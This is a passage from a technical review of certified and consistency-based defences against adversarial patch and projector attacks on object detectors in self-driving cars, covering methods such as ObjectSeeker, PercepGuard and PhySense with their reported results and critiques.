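Pooling all the boxes would find most objects but would also report the same car dozens of times, often as just its front or back half. ObjectSeeker removes duplicates in two steps. It first deletes any box from a masked copy if more than 60% of that box's area lies inside a box with the same label from the original image. It then groups the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and replaces each group with one box enclosing them all. When there is no attack, the first step deletes nearly all the boxes from the masked copies, so the output is almost the same as the ordinary detector's.

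An attacker who knows this procedure can try to exploit the deletion step. The patch is visible in the original image, so the attacker may control the boxes there and could create one that deletes a correct box from a masked copy. The certificate has to rule this out. Let *m* be the area of the correct box from the masked copy, *o* the part of that area that lies outside the object's true box, and *g* the area of the true box. A box that deletes the correct one must overlap it by more than 0.6*m*. At most *o* of this overlap can lie outside the object, so the deleting box covers more than this share of the object:

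(0.6*m* − *o*) / *g*

Suppose the true box of a pedestrian has an area of 10,000 pixels, and a masked copy gives a box of 6,000 pixels, 500 of them outside the true box. The formula gives (3,600 − 500)/10,000, or 0.31. If the box survives, it covers 55% of the pedestrian. If the attacker deletes it, the box that replaces it has the same label and covers more than 31%. Merging boxes can only increase the coverage. But if 4,000 of the 6,000 pixels lay outside the true box, the formula would give a negative number. Such a box couldn't support a certificate, because the attacker could replace it with one that missed the pedestrian entirely.

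An object is certified if, for every patch position the threat model allows, at least one mask covers the whole patch and produces a box for which the formula gives a value above the required IoA, normally zero. ObjectSeeker never raises an alarm, so the guarantee for a certified object is that the output always includes a box with the right label that covers part of the object.

The output may also include wrong boxes. A certified stop sign might have a second box with a different label, and the car would have to choose between them. The correct box may also be far too large, since a box the size of the whole image has an IoA of 1 with everything in it. Xiang and colleagues point out that this makes the guarantee formally equivalent to an alarm. A defence could satisfy the same definition by reporting one image-sized box for each type of object whenever it suspected an attack, but those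 boxes would not help the car decide where to steer.

Another version guarantees an IoU above 0.5, which is enough to locate the object reasonably well. It works only when the patch is far from the object. With the YOLOR detector, it certified 48.3% of the objects in VOC, a set of photographs with 20 types of object, and 37.8% of those in COCO, a harder set with 80 types.

### Certified recall by patch position

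The table compares the two defences on the YOLOR detector against one square patch covering 1% of the image. "On" means at least part of the patch is inside the object's box, "far" means the gap between the patch and the object is more than 10% of the image's width and height, and "near" covers everything in between. Xiang and colleagues ran both defences, with the detector set to find 80% of objects on clean images in VOC and KITTI, and 60% in COCO. The ObjectSeeker figures include the guarantee for the label.

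| Dataset | Defence | Patch far | Patch near | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

Xiang and colleagues report that DetectorGuard certifies about 30% of VOC objects and 10% of COCO objects, even when the patch is kept far from the object. ObjectSeeker did much better, particularly on driving images. It certified 82.3% of objects on KITTI, more than the 80% that the detector finds without an attack, because the clean test requires an IoU above 0.5, while the certificate accepts a box that covers any part of the object.

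The last column matters most for stickers on signs or vehicles. Xiang and colleagues found that a certificate against a patch on the object also holds for every other patch position, so this column gives the certified recall against an attacker who can put the patch anywhere. On KITTI, that recall is about one object in ten. The KITTI tests covered only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so there is no figure for traffic signs.

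These numbers drop further if detection must cover more than a small part of the object. Averaged over values of the required IoA, ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for near ones and 4.4% for patches on the object. Replacing YOLOR with a detector based on the Swin Transformer raised the far-patch figure to 68.0% on VOC, but lowered it to 34.9% on COCO and 68.8% on KITTI.

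When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall on VOC barely changed for patches far from or near the object, but fell steadily for patches on it. Making the patch long and thin had little effect. With the area held at 1%, certified recall for patches on the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% for every rectangle they tried.

A sticker also takes up more of the image as the car approaches. A sticker that covers a fifth of a sign takes up 1% of the image when the sign fills 5% of it. If the car gets any closer, the sticker exceeds the limit in the table. But the sign is larger by then, and ObjectSeeker certifies large objects more often than small ones.

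There is less evidence on multiple patches. ObjectSeeker combines its masks in pairs to defend against two patches. When each patch covered 0.5% of the image, it certified 51.7% of VOC objects with the patches far from the object, 24.6% with them near it and 5.1% with them on it. There were too many pairs of patch positions to check them all, so Xiang and colleagues tested only one in 2,500, on 200 images. An object that passed might still be vulnerable to a pair they skipped, so these figures are estimates of what a full proof would certify.

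Processing all these masks takes time. Xiang and colleagues cut it to 40 milliseconds per image by using smaller images, eight graphics cards, and 10 lines in each direction instead of 30. This faster version still certified 58.4% of VOC objects against far patches.

### Naming what is in the scene, or labelling every pixel

Listing the types of object in an image without locating them is less demanding than detection. *PatchDEMUX* certifies such lists by splitting the task into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a bicycle?", and applying PatchCleanser's double masking to each. When the proof fails for a type, the procedure counts that type as one an attacker can hide if it is present, or make appear if it is absent. This gives lower limits on both recall and precision, the share of reported types that are actually there. PatchDEMUX therefore covers appearing attacks, unlike DetectorGuard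 and ObjectSeeker.

Treating each question separately is too pessimistic when the attacker has only one patch. Suppose an image shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and the proof fails for all three. The dog and the bicycle may be vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner, and the people only to one near the top. A single patch can't be in both places, so it can hide at most two of the three types. The certified recall for this image is therefore one third instead of zero.

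The researchers measured performance by average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, tracking the vulnerable positions raised the certified average precision on COCO from 41.8% to 44.9%. On clean images, the defended model reached 85.3%, compared with 91.1% for the undefended one. On VOC, the certified figure was 56.0%. For driving, the main weakness is that the guarantee doesn't cover where objects are or how many there are. "Person" is still a correct answer if a patch hides a pedestrian crossing the road while another stands on the pavement.

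Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, which lets a car separate road from kerb. Yatsura and colleagues adapted both partial-image voting and mask agreement to this task in 2022. The 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues rated the resulting defence low on both certified robustness and clean performance, and found that it needed a lot of computation. The reported clean performance was also overstated because it left out false alarms.

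### Randomised smoothing and statistical guarantees

The proofs so far work because a patch leaves most of the image unchanged. They don't help if the attacker can change the whole image slightly, or if a vehicle's entire appearance changes as it turns. For changes like these, researchers often use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer.

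Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation *σ*, and that the model labels a noisy copy "stop" with probability at least *p*₁ and gives any other single label with probability at most *p*₂. The smoothed answer then can't change as long as the attack is smaller than this radius:

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The size of an attack is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values.

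The formula follows from the large overlap between noisy copies of the clean image and those of the attacked image, which limits how much the model's answers to the two sets can differ. An attack of length *d* can't lower the probability of "stop" below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/*σ*) or raise a rival's above Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) + *d*/*σ*). These two limits are equal when *d* = *R*, so "stop" remains the most likely answer under any smaller attack.

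With *σ* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64 for colour values between 0 and 1. This is far too small to cover a sticker, since turning a patch of 32 × 32 pixels from black to white is a change of length about 55. If the attack spreads evenly over a 224 × 224 image instead, the radius allows each colour value to change by less than 0.002.

Unlike the certificates for masking and strip voting, this guarantee is statistical. There are too many possible noise patterns to calculate *p*₁ exactly, so the tester has to estimate it from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "stop", the tester can be 95% confident that *p*₁ is at least about 0.88, which reduces the radius to about 0.6. The chance that an unlucky sample has produced a false certificate is up to 5%, regardless of the attacker's skill.

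Box coordinates are numbers, so they can't be decided by a majority vote across the noisy copies. Median smoothing takes the median of each coordinate instead, because a few extreme values can shift an average a long way but hardly affect a median. Xiang and Mittal note that a detector smoothed this way lost more than 10 percentage points of average precision on clean COCO images, compared with less than one for DetectorGuard.

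### LiDAR point clouds

A LiDAR scan is a list of points in space, and an attacker can add, remove or move some of them. Most of the points stay the same, as most pixels do in a patch attack, so voting works here too. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) has a classifier label many small random samples of the points and takes the majority label. If the attacker changes only a few points, most samples contain none of them. The guarantee is statistical because the defence can't try every possible sample.

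*PointCert* (2023), by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, makes the guarantee deterministic. It divides the points into separate groups by applying a fixed hash function to their coordinates, and each group gets one vote. Adding or removing a point changes only one group, while moving a point can change two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Suppose "car" gets 60 votes and the next label gets 20. Each changed group can cut the lead by two, so the label is guaranteed to stay "car" if an attacker adds up to 19 points or moves up to nine.

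Both methods classify the points of a single object, so they have the same limitation as the certificates for cropped images. They don't prove that a car will find the object in a full street scan.

### A camera and LiDAR together

*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR. In its threat model, the attacker can rotate the car in front by up to 30 degrees in either direction or place it anywhere between 10 and 15 metres ahead, but can't add a sticker. Both changes affect the image and the point cloud. The aim is to prove, for every position in the range, that the system detects the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, or that the 3D box it predicts has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one.

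COMMIT adds separate noise to the image and the point cloud, because suitable noise levels for the two sensors may differ. It then divides the range of positions into small steps. For rotation, there are 600 steps of 0.1 degrees, and the researchers ran the detector on 1,000 noisy copies at each one. This leaves the angles between the tested ones. Let *M*ᵢ be the furthest that the image at any angle can be from the image at the nearest tested angle, and *M*ₚ the same distance for the point cloud. With noise levels *σ*ᵢ and *σ*ₚ, the combined distance is

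*D* = √(*M*ᵢ²/*σ*ᵢ² + *M*ₚ²/*σ*ₚ²)

The median confidence at any angle is then at least the lowest Φ(−*D*) percentile found at the tested angles. If *D* is 0.5, for example, this is the 31st percentile. So if at least 69% of noisy copies at every tested angle give a confidence above 0.8, the median is above 0.8 at every angle in between. To certify the box, COMMIT calculates a range for each coordinate in the same way, then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have.

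The certificate has a confidence level of 95% and assumes that, within each small step, the image and point cloud differ most at the ends of the step. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

Five models were tested on 62 rotation and 62 distance scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows the share of scenarios certified over the full range.

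| Model | Sensors | Rotation: detected | Rotation: IoU | Distance: detected | Distance: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | both | 99.7% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues highlight certified detection in all the rotation scenarios and a certified accurate box in 53.2% of them, but these results come from different models. FocalsConv had certified detection in every scenario but no certified boxes. The 53.2% figure is from CLOCs, which had certified detection in only half the scenarios.

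The 99.7% figure for MVX-Net must be an error. A certificate is a lower limit on performance, so it can't exceed the 93.5% of scenarios in which the smoothed model detected the car when the researchers searched for the worst angle. A result of 99.7% is also impossible with 62 scenarios, because a single failure would lower it to 98.4%.

Adding a sensor didn't always help. In the rotation test, the camera-only model had a higher certified detection rate than CLOCs. FocalsConv scored 100% under rotation but zero when the distance varied, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it relies too heavily on the image. The LiDAR-only model, SECOND, scored zero for detection because its confidence fell below 0.8, even though its boxes were certifiably accurate in every scenario for rotations of up to 20 degrees.

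The certification procedure has to render the car at hundreds of angles, so developers can run it before deployment but can't use it to certify a live frame. Once deployed, the smoothed model still has to process many noisy copies of each frame. Yin, Zhao and Yan, who reviewed certified methods for driving perception, recommend work on reducing the number of copies.

### From detected objects to driving decisions

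None of these certificates covers the car's decisions. The newest patch defences, including HiCert (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and MRCert (the same group, 2026), still certify labels for whole images. ObjectSeeker's results date from 2022 and used detectors from 2021. COMMIT is more recent, but it certifies the detection of one vehicle in a simulator against changes in that vehicle's position, not against stickers or specially shaped objects.

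A proof for a complete driving system would have to trace an attack's effects through the tracker, the prediction module and the planner, and show that the car still brakes or steers correctly. An end-to-end driving model, which goes from sensor data to a planned path in a single network, doesn't have to use an intermediate list of boxes, so the proof would have to bound how far an attack could move that path. In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues left open whether a proof for a whole system would be easier or harder than one for a single module. A car with several sensors could use depth data when the proof for the camera image fails, but each extra module adds behaviour that the proof has to cover.

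## How does an object's movement reveal a false label?

If a sticker makes a detector label a car "person", the car still has a wide bounding box and travels at the speed of the traffic, unlike a person. A consistency check can therefore infer what an object is from its track alone and compare the result with the detector's label. Such a check has no formal guarantee, but it works on whole street scenes and doesn't depend on whether the attacker used a sticker, a screen or a projector.

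### Guessing the label from the track

PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues published in 2023, takes as input the track that the car's own detector and tracker produce, and does not use the image itself. For each frame, the track contains the horizontal and vertical position of the bounding box's centre and the box's height and width.

These numbers are a good guide to the type of object. Man and colleagues examined BDD100K, a large set of videos filmed from cars in the United States. Other cars mostly appeared near the centre of the image, while pedestrians appeared at the sides, more often on the right, where the pavement is closer. A car that started at the centre was usually still there five frames later. A pedestrian who started there, far ahead on the pavement, usually drifted to the right as the camera approached.

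PercepGuard learns such patterns with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. For each object the car is tracking, it works as follows:

1. Start with a blank summary, *g*₀.
2. When frame *i* arrives, combine the new box *b*ᵢ with the previous summary: *g*ᵢ = *R*(*b*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ₋₁), where *R* is the trained network.
3. Convert the summary into a probability for each class, such as 78% for "car" and 5% for "person".
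4. Once the track is long enough, compare the likeliest class with the detector's label. If they differ, raise the alarm.

The network learns from ordinary driving and needs no examples of attacks. It has only 50 memory units and updates only once per frame.

Accuracy on unattacked tracks stopped improving after four or five frames. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds for a camera that records 30 frames a second. However, the BDD100K videos in their test had only five frames a second, so five frames took about a second. At 30 frames a second, five frames would contain a sixth as much movement, and the test doesn't show that this would be enough.

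### A car labelled "person" at 40 mph

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 40 mph (about 18 metres per second), 30 metres behind another car moving at the same speed. A patch on the car in front makes the detector label it "person". If the planner uses that label, it may brake hard.

In a video with five frames a second, the first and fifth frames are 0.8 seconds apart. In that time, the gap to a real person standing 30 metres ahead would shrink to about 16 metres. An object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the person's box would nearly double in height. The box around the car in front hardly changes, because the gap between the cars stays the same. At 30 frames a second, five frames would cover only 0.13 seconds, and the person's box would grow by about 9%, which is much harder to tell apart from ordinary errors in the boxes.

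When a self-driving car is waiting at a crossing, a pedestrian standing in front of it can produce the same steady box in the centre of the image as a car. PercepGuard can still tell the two apart by shape, since a car's box is wide and a pedestrian's is tall and narrow. An attacker who doesn't know about PercepGuard has no reason to change the box's shape, so PercepGuard still classifies the track as "car" and raises the alarm.

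An attacker who does know about it can design the patch to make the box tall and narrow as well. To make this harder, Man and colleagues added the self-driving car's own speed to the network's input. The speed has three components, so each frame supplies seven numbers instead of four. A steady, narrow box is normal for a pedestrian when the car has stopped, but if the car is moving at 40 mph, it would mean the pedestrian was running just as fast.

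They also tried adding the object's speed relative to the car, as measured by LiDAR or radar. This helped less than adding the car's own speed, since the network can already infer much of the relative speed, but not the car's own, from how the box grows or shrinks. Neither speed made the network more accurate on unattacked tracks, so they are useful because they expose contradictions.

### Results on recorded and simulated driving

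PercepGuard had a false positive rate of 5% per track on BDD100K and 8% on videos from the CARLA simulator. Man and colleagues attribute the difference to the detector, YOLOv3, which was trained on real photographs and drew less accurate boxes on simulated images.

At a false-alarm rate of 5% per track, a car that starts tracking 20 new objects a minute will average one false alarm a minute. The rate in continuous use could be higher, because PercepGuard repeats its comparison with every new frame, so a long track has more chances to produce a false alarm.

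Man and colleagues digitally added patches to cars in the BDD100K videos to make the detector label them "person". The smallest patches, 20 × 20 pixels in a 416 × 416 image, changed the label of 83% of the cars, and the largest, 60 × 60 pixels, changed 93%. When the attacker did not know about the defence, PercepGuard detected 99.6% of the successful attacks with the smallest patches and 100% of those with larger ones.

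The method did almost as well with a different detector, Faster R-CNN, detecting 98% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 5%. This supports the claim that it doesn't depend on a particular detector. It is more sensitive to its training data. When Man and colleagues trained the network on simulated tracks and tested it on BDD100K, it still detected 92% of attacks with the smallest patches, but the false positive rate rose to 17%. They also warn against training it in the United States and using it unchanged in the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the other side of the road.

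### Road trials with a screen and a projector

Man and colleagues then tested PercepGuard on the road. They displayed attack images on a 40-inch monitor mounted on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashcam, which also recorded the car's speed. In other runs, a projector on the following car's dashboard cast the images onto the truck. They drove in a parking garage by day and night, but on a campus street only at night, because sunlight overwhelmed both the monitor and the projector. They counted an attack as effective if it produced the wrong label in three consecutive frames.

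Some attacks used ordinary pictures of people or stop signs, and others used adversarial patches designed to make the detector label the truck "person". PercepGuard, trained on simulated tracks and given the car's speed, caught 43 of the 45 attacks. It caught every displayed stop sign because real stop signs don't move along the road ahead of a car.

Both misses involved pictures of people, and the two vehicles were moving at only about 2 mph. That is a slow walking pace, so the track was consistent with a real person. The method is prone to this failure because a car in slow traffic can move just as a pedestrian does. Man and colleagues argue that a human driver would have time to intervene at such speeds, but a driverless car couldn't rely on this.

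The attacks were less effective on the road than in the digital tests. When attackers were unaware of the defence, adversarial patches on the monitor succeeded in 52% of attempts and projected patches in 27%. The patches that worked also made the bounding boxes jump around more than in simulation, which helped PercepGuard detect them.

The measured rate of 96% comes from only 45 attacks, so its 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 99% if the attacks were independent. Man and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for the road trials, so they don't show how often the system would raise an alarm behind an ordinary truck.

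### Adding size, texture and other road users

A bounding box is a crude record of how an object moves, because its position and size depend on the object's distance as well as its real dimensions, and an attack can distort the box. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) first reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, then combines movement with other evidence. It can also suggest the right label, which the planner needs in order to do more than slow down.

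PhySense uses an existing neural network to turn each object in the camera image into a 3D box with eight corners. The average of the corners gives the object's position, and changes in position from frame to frame give its velocity and acceleration. If *f* is the number of frames per second and *c*(*t*) is the position along one axis, the acceleration is

*a*(*t*) = *f*² × [*c*(*t*) − 2*c*(*t* − 1/*f*) + *c*(*t* − 2/*f*)]

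This formula magnifies small errors. At 10 frames a second, an error of 10 centimetres in the middle position changes the estimated acceleration by 20 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration of gravity. Partly for this reason, PhySense ignores vertical movement, which is usually small compared with the measurement errors.

It then collects four kinds of evidence about each object:

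- **Size.** PhySense compares the length, width and height of the 3D box with those of labelled objects in existing datasets. If 90% of the objects of a certain length are cars, that length gives "car" a probability of 0.9.
- **Texture.** It samples eight small regions at random from inside the object's bounding box and classifies their surface patterns, which differ between metal and clothing, for example. A sticker that covers part of a car leaves other regions unchanged.
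- **Behaviour.** A second recurrent network reads the object's position, speed, acceleration and size over time and identifies what it is doing, such as "vehicle turning left". Simple physical rules then exclude impossible answers. The researchers labelled 13,857 examples to train this network, because existing datasets covered too few types of behaviour.
- **Interactions.** PhySense checks whether two objects are on course to reach the same point at about the same time, or are very close together. If so, it applies rules to identify the interaction, such as a car yielding to a cyclist. Other drivers respond to the real object, whatever label the detector gives it. A driver behind a car mislabelled "person" still keeps pace with it.

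PhySense combines this evidence using a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels connected objects together instead of one at a time. Each object is a node in a graph, and each interaction is a link between two nodes. The score for a set of labels is the sum of the evidence from each object's size, texture and behaviour and from each interaction. Training sets class-specific weights for behaviour and interactions. PhySense chooses the set of labels with the highest score.

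Suppose the detector labels the car ahead "person". The object's size contributes 0.7 to the score for "car" and 0.05 to the score for "person". Its texture contributes 0.6 to "car" and 0.2 to "person", and its behaviour contributes 0.8 and 0.1. A second car is following it, which adds 0.5 to "car" and 0.1 to "person". The totals are 2.6 for "car" and 0.45 for "person". PhySense raises an alarm because the higher-scoring label differs from the detector's, and it proposes "car" as the correction. A patch would have to distort several kinds of evidence at once to change this result.

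To save time, PhySense reuses an object's label from earlier frames if it matched the detector's label then and still does. With this and other shortcuts, PhySense took an average of 0.037 seconds per input.

### How well PhySense detects and corrects labels

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on short videos, each following one object for several to a few dozen frames. The videos came from KITTI, CARLA and nuScenes, another large set of recordings from cars. They used three existing attacks: the sticker method that Eykholt and colleagues used on stop signs, a patch attack first developed for image-captioning systems, and a projector attack. They digitally adjusted each pattern to follow the angle of the moving object, and counted only objects that the detector labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly during it.

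| Dataset | Patch | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | large | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.14% |
| nuScenes | small | 100% | 98.15% | 4.76% |
| KITTI | large | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| KITTI | small | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| CARLA | large | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.05% |
| CARLA | small | 99.85% | 98.94% | 5.23% |

Correcting a label is harder than detecting a false one, because PhySense has to find the right label as well as detect that the given one is wrong. Most of its errors confused cars with trucks, which can be similar in size and move similarly. Yu and colleagues argue that these mistakes matter little for safety, since a self-driving car would respond to either vehicle in a similar way.

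The paper's false negative rate casts some doubt on its nuScenes results. The rate is about 5.5%, defined as the share of cases in which both the detector and PhySense gave a wrong label. But if PhySense corrected more than 98% of the detector's wrong labels, both could have been wrong in fewer than 2% of cases. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the true detection rate on nuScenes may be lower than the one in the table.

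The researchers tested how much each kind of evidence contributed by removing one at a time and retraining the system. Correction accuracy fell from 98.3% to 70.2% without size, 83.3% without behaviour, 87.0% without texture and 88.6% without interactions. Movement therefore made a large difference, but size mattered more. A car in traffic at 2 mph moves at about walking pace but is several times longer than a pedestrian, so size can help even when movement can't.

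For the road tests, Yu and colleagues recorded 8.6 hours of driving with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3. They used printed paper, screens and a projector to put attack patterns on a small two-door car and an SUV, in places including parking lots, residential streets and main roads. Correction accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets, mainly because passing vehicles and pedestrians sometimes blocked the view and disrupted the 3D reconstruction. The screens and projector often failed in daylight, so the team tested those attacks in the dark or indoors.

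The researchers used the Tesla only to record video, which they ran through their own detector and PhySense. The tests therefore don't show whether the patterns would have fooled Tesla's software or how PhySense would have affected the car's driving.

Another PhySense experiment replaced the camera-based 3D reconstruction with boxes from a LiDAR detector, but still used the camera for visual evidence. Accuracy fell to 85.6%, although nobody had attacked the LiDAR. The LiDAR detector sometimes missed objects, and PhySense can't check an object without a box. A second sensor measures position more directly, but its mistakes also affect the check.

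### Treating jitter as evidence

*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses unstable boxes as a sign of an attack, whereas PercepGuard and PhySense treat them mainly as a nuisance. A physical pattern rarely works equally well in every frame, because the angle, distance and lighting keep changing. The detector's boxes therefore shift and change size between frames, even though the real object is moving smoothly.

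Their defence describes an object's movement by its position on the ground, its length, width and height, and its speed and acceleration along two axes. It encodes these nine numbers in two ways, one suited to slow changes, such as a car gradually braking, and the other to rapid jitter. A transformer, a type of neural network that can relate every frame in a sequence to every other, compares both encodings with visual features from inside the detector. If the visual features that fit the slow movement differ from those that fit the jitter, the network uses the difference to adjust its representation of the object's appearance.

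The network finally produces two sets of class probabilities, one based on appearance and one based on movement. The defence measures the conflict between them with a score that the researchers call an energy. If *P*ₐ(*y*) is the probability of class *y* based on appearance and *P*ₘ(*y*) is the probability based on movement, the score is

*E* = Σ [*P*ₘ(*y*) − *P*ₐ(*y*)] × ln[*P*ₘ(*y*)/*P*ₐ(*y*)]

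where the sum covers all classes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, calculated in both directions and added together.

If appearance gives "car" 90% and "person" 10%, while movement gives them 80% and 20%, the disagreement score is 0.08. If appearance gives "car" 30% and "person" 70%, while movement gives them 70% and 30%, the score is 0.68. The defence reports an attack and uses the label based on movement if the score exceeds a threshold of 0.2, and otherwise keeps the label based on appearance.

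Automatic correction makes false alarms more serious, because the defence replaces a correct label with a wrong one if the object's movement matches the wrong class and the score passes the threshold. Hard braking can briefly push the score of an unattacked car to the threshold or slightly above it. Genuine bicycles and pedestrians are also harder to distinguish from attacks than buses and trucks are, because they move less smoothly.

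Unlike PercepGuard, this network learned from examples of attacks as well as ordinary driving. The researchers trained it on BDD100K with Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method, then tested it on the same three kinds of attack as PhySense. The table gives results for the sticker and projector attacks, using large (100 × 100 pixel) and small (60 × 60 pixel) patterns. "FP" is the false positive rate.

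| Attack | nuScenes: detected | nuScenes: FP | BDD100K: detected | BDD100K: FP | KITTI: detected | KITTI: FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, large | 93.5% | 4.1% | 95.2% | 3.5% | 97.1% | 1.5% |
| Sticker, small | 90.2% | 5.5% | 92.1% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 7.8% |
| Projector, large | 89.2% | 5.5% | 91.2% | 4.8% | 94.5% | 2.6% |
| Projector, small | 85.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 12.5% | 91.2% | 9.0% |

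Correction accuracy was usually one to three percentage points lower than detection. In the hardest case, small projected patterns on BDD100K, it was 75.8%.

The false positive rates are difficult to interpret. The paper defines them using only unattacked samples, so they shouldn't depend on the size or type of the attack. On BDD100K, however, they range from 3.5% to 12.5%, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. It is also unclear whether the rates are per clip or per frame, because the paper describes the same 21,763 nuScenes samples as clips in one place and frames in another.

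Removing either part of the movement data made the defence much worse. Against large stickers on nuScenes, detection fell from 93.5% to 78.5% without the jitter and to 81.8% without the slow movement, while false positives rose from 4.1% to more than 21% in both cases. Removing the jitter caused slightly more false positives than removing the slow movement did, so the figures don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that jitter mainly helps to catch attacks and slow movement mainly prevents false positives.

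The researchers also connected the trained network to two other detectors without retraining it. For medium-sized stickers on BDD100K, detection fell from 93.6% to 84.2% with Faster R-CNN and 83.2% with CenterNet. False positives more than doubled, from 3.9% to 8.9% and 9.5%. The defence can therefore work with a new detector, but a manufacturer would probably want to retrain the network or at least adjust the threshold.

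### What the detection rates cover

None of these three defences can guarantee that it will detect the next attack. Unlike a certificate, a 99% detection rate covers only the attacks, objects and detector tested, and it puts no upper limit on how often a different attack could succeed.

PercepGuard, for example, scored perfectly against larger patches, but the program that designed those patches searched only for ways to change the detector's label. It didn't also try to produce a believable track, so the score is little evidence that no patch can do both. Man and colleagues showed that some patches can, and Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, designed an attack on target-tracking drones to stay consistent over time and so evade checks of this kind.

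Even for known attacks, the detection rate can change with the test conditions. On nuScenes, Yu and colleagues reported a rate of 99.65% for PhySense against large patches, while Liu and colleagues measured 91.5% against large stickers.

### False labels that fit the movement

Some false labels don't contradict the object's movement. If an attacker makes a detector label a truck "car", the track would look normal for either vehicle. An attack that hides the object from the detector may leave no track to check.

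An attacker can also target the track itself. In one such attack, tracker hijacking, the bounding box of a car ahead drifts sideways as if the car were changing lanes. The self-driving car may then accelerate into the vehicle, which is still in front of it, even though the label is right and the apparent movement is normal for a car. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of PercepGuard's creators, points out that PercepGuard doesn't check for this. The VOGUES system looks for an object's parts, such as wheels or limbs, and raises an alarm if they aren't where the track places the object. Against attackers unaware of it, VOGUES detected 99.5% of digital attacks and 93.9% of physical ones.

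Movement is also little help with the stickered stop sign. A stop sign and a speed limit sign both stand still beside the road, so a car driving past records much the same track for each. Man and colleagues put all traffic signs into a single class in their simulated data, so PercepGuard could notice a sign labelled "person" but not a stop sign labelled "Speed Limit 45". Yu and colleagues mention that vehicles slow down at stop signs, which could in principle reveal the true label, but neither their tests nor those of Liu and colleagues included signs.

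## What else can be checked for consistency?

A defence needs evidence from outside the object's own track to catch mislabelled signs and hidden objects. Researchers have tried using surrounding objects, the previous frame, a second neural network, extra cameras, LiDAR and the self-driving car's own motion.

### The rest of the scene

Some objects often appear together, and others almost never do. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) introduced SCEME, a system that learns four kinds of context, covering how objects relate to each other and to the whole scene. It trains a separate autoencoder for each class of object. An autoencoder is a network that compresses and then rebuilds its input, and it rebuilds familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones. If the detector labels an object "boat", the "boat" autoencoder tries to rebuild the object's features and context, and a poor result suggests that the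 label is false. On two large datasets, SCEME's detection performance was over 20% better than a leading method that ignored context.

SCENE-BERT, from *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021), checks only which objects occur together, using a language model to test whether each label fits with the others. It performed slightly worse than SCEME overall but detected some attacks that SCEME missed, such as one that changed a horse's label to "dining table". The researchers suspect that SCEME's autoencoders relied too much on the object's appearance in these cases.

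On the road, a false label usually suits the scene, unlike in the horse and dining table examples. SCENE-BERT can't detect an attack that changes "bus" to "car", for instance. Its creators argue that this mistake is less dangerous, because a self-driving car is unlikely to hit a bus just because it has labelled it "car". The argument doesn't work for traffic signs, because "Stop" and "Speed Limit 45" both belong beside a road, but confusing them could send the car straight through a junction. Han and colleagues add that context checks have little information to use in the countryside or in poor light, when the detector may report hardly any other objects.

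### The previous frame

Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a model's output should change little from one to the next. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) checks this using optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the image has moved between frames. It uses the flow to predict the current frame from earlier ones, then compares the model's output on the predicted frame with its output on the real one. A large difference suggests an attack.

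The detection rate stayed almost the same when the attacker had access to AdvIT and designed the attack to evade it. Each check took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. A car travelling at 40 mph covers about 7 metres in 0.4 seconds.

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT against attacks that alter the video frames too faintly for a person to notice. A sticker is part of the scene and moves with the sign, so optical flow would carry it into the predicted frame. The model could then give both frames the same false label, so AdvIT's results are weak evidence that it would catch a sticker.

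### A second network on the same image

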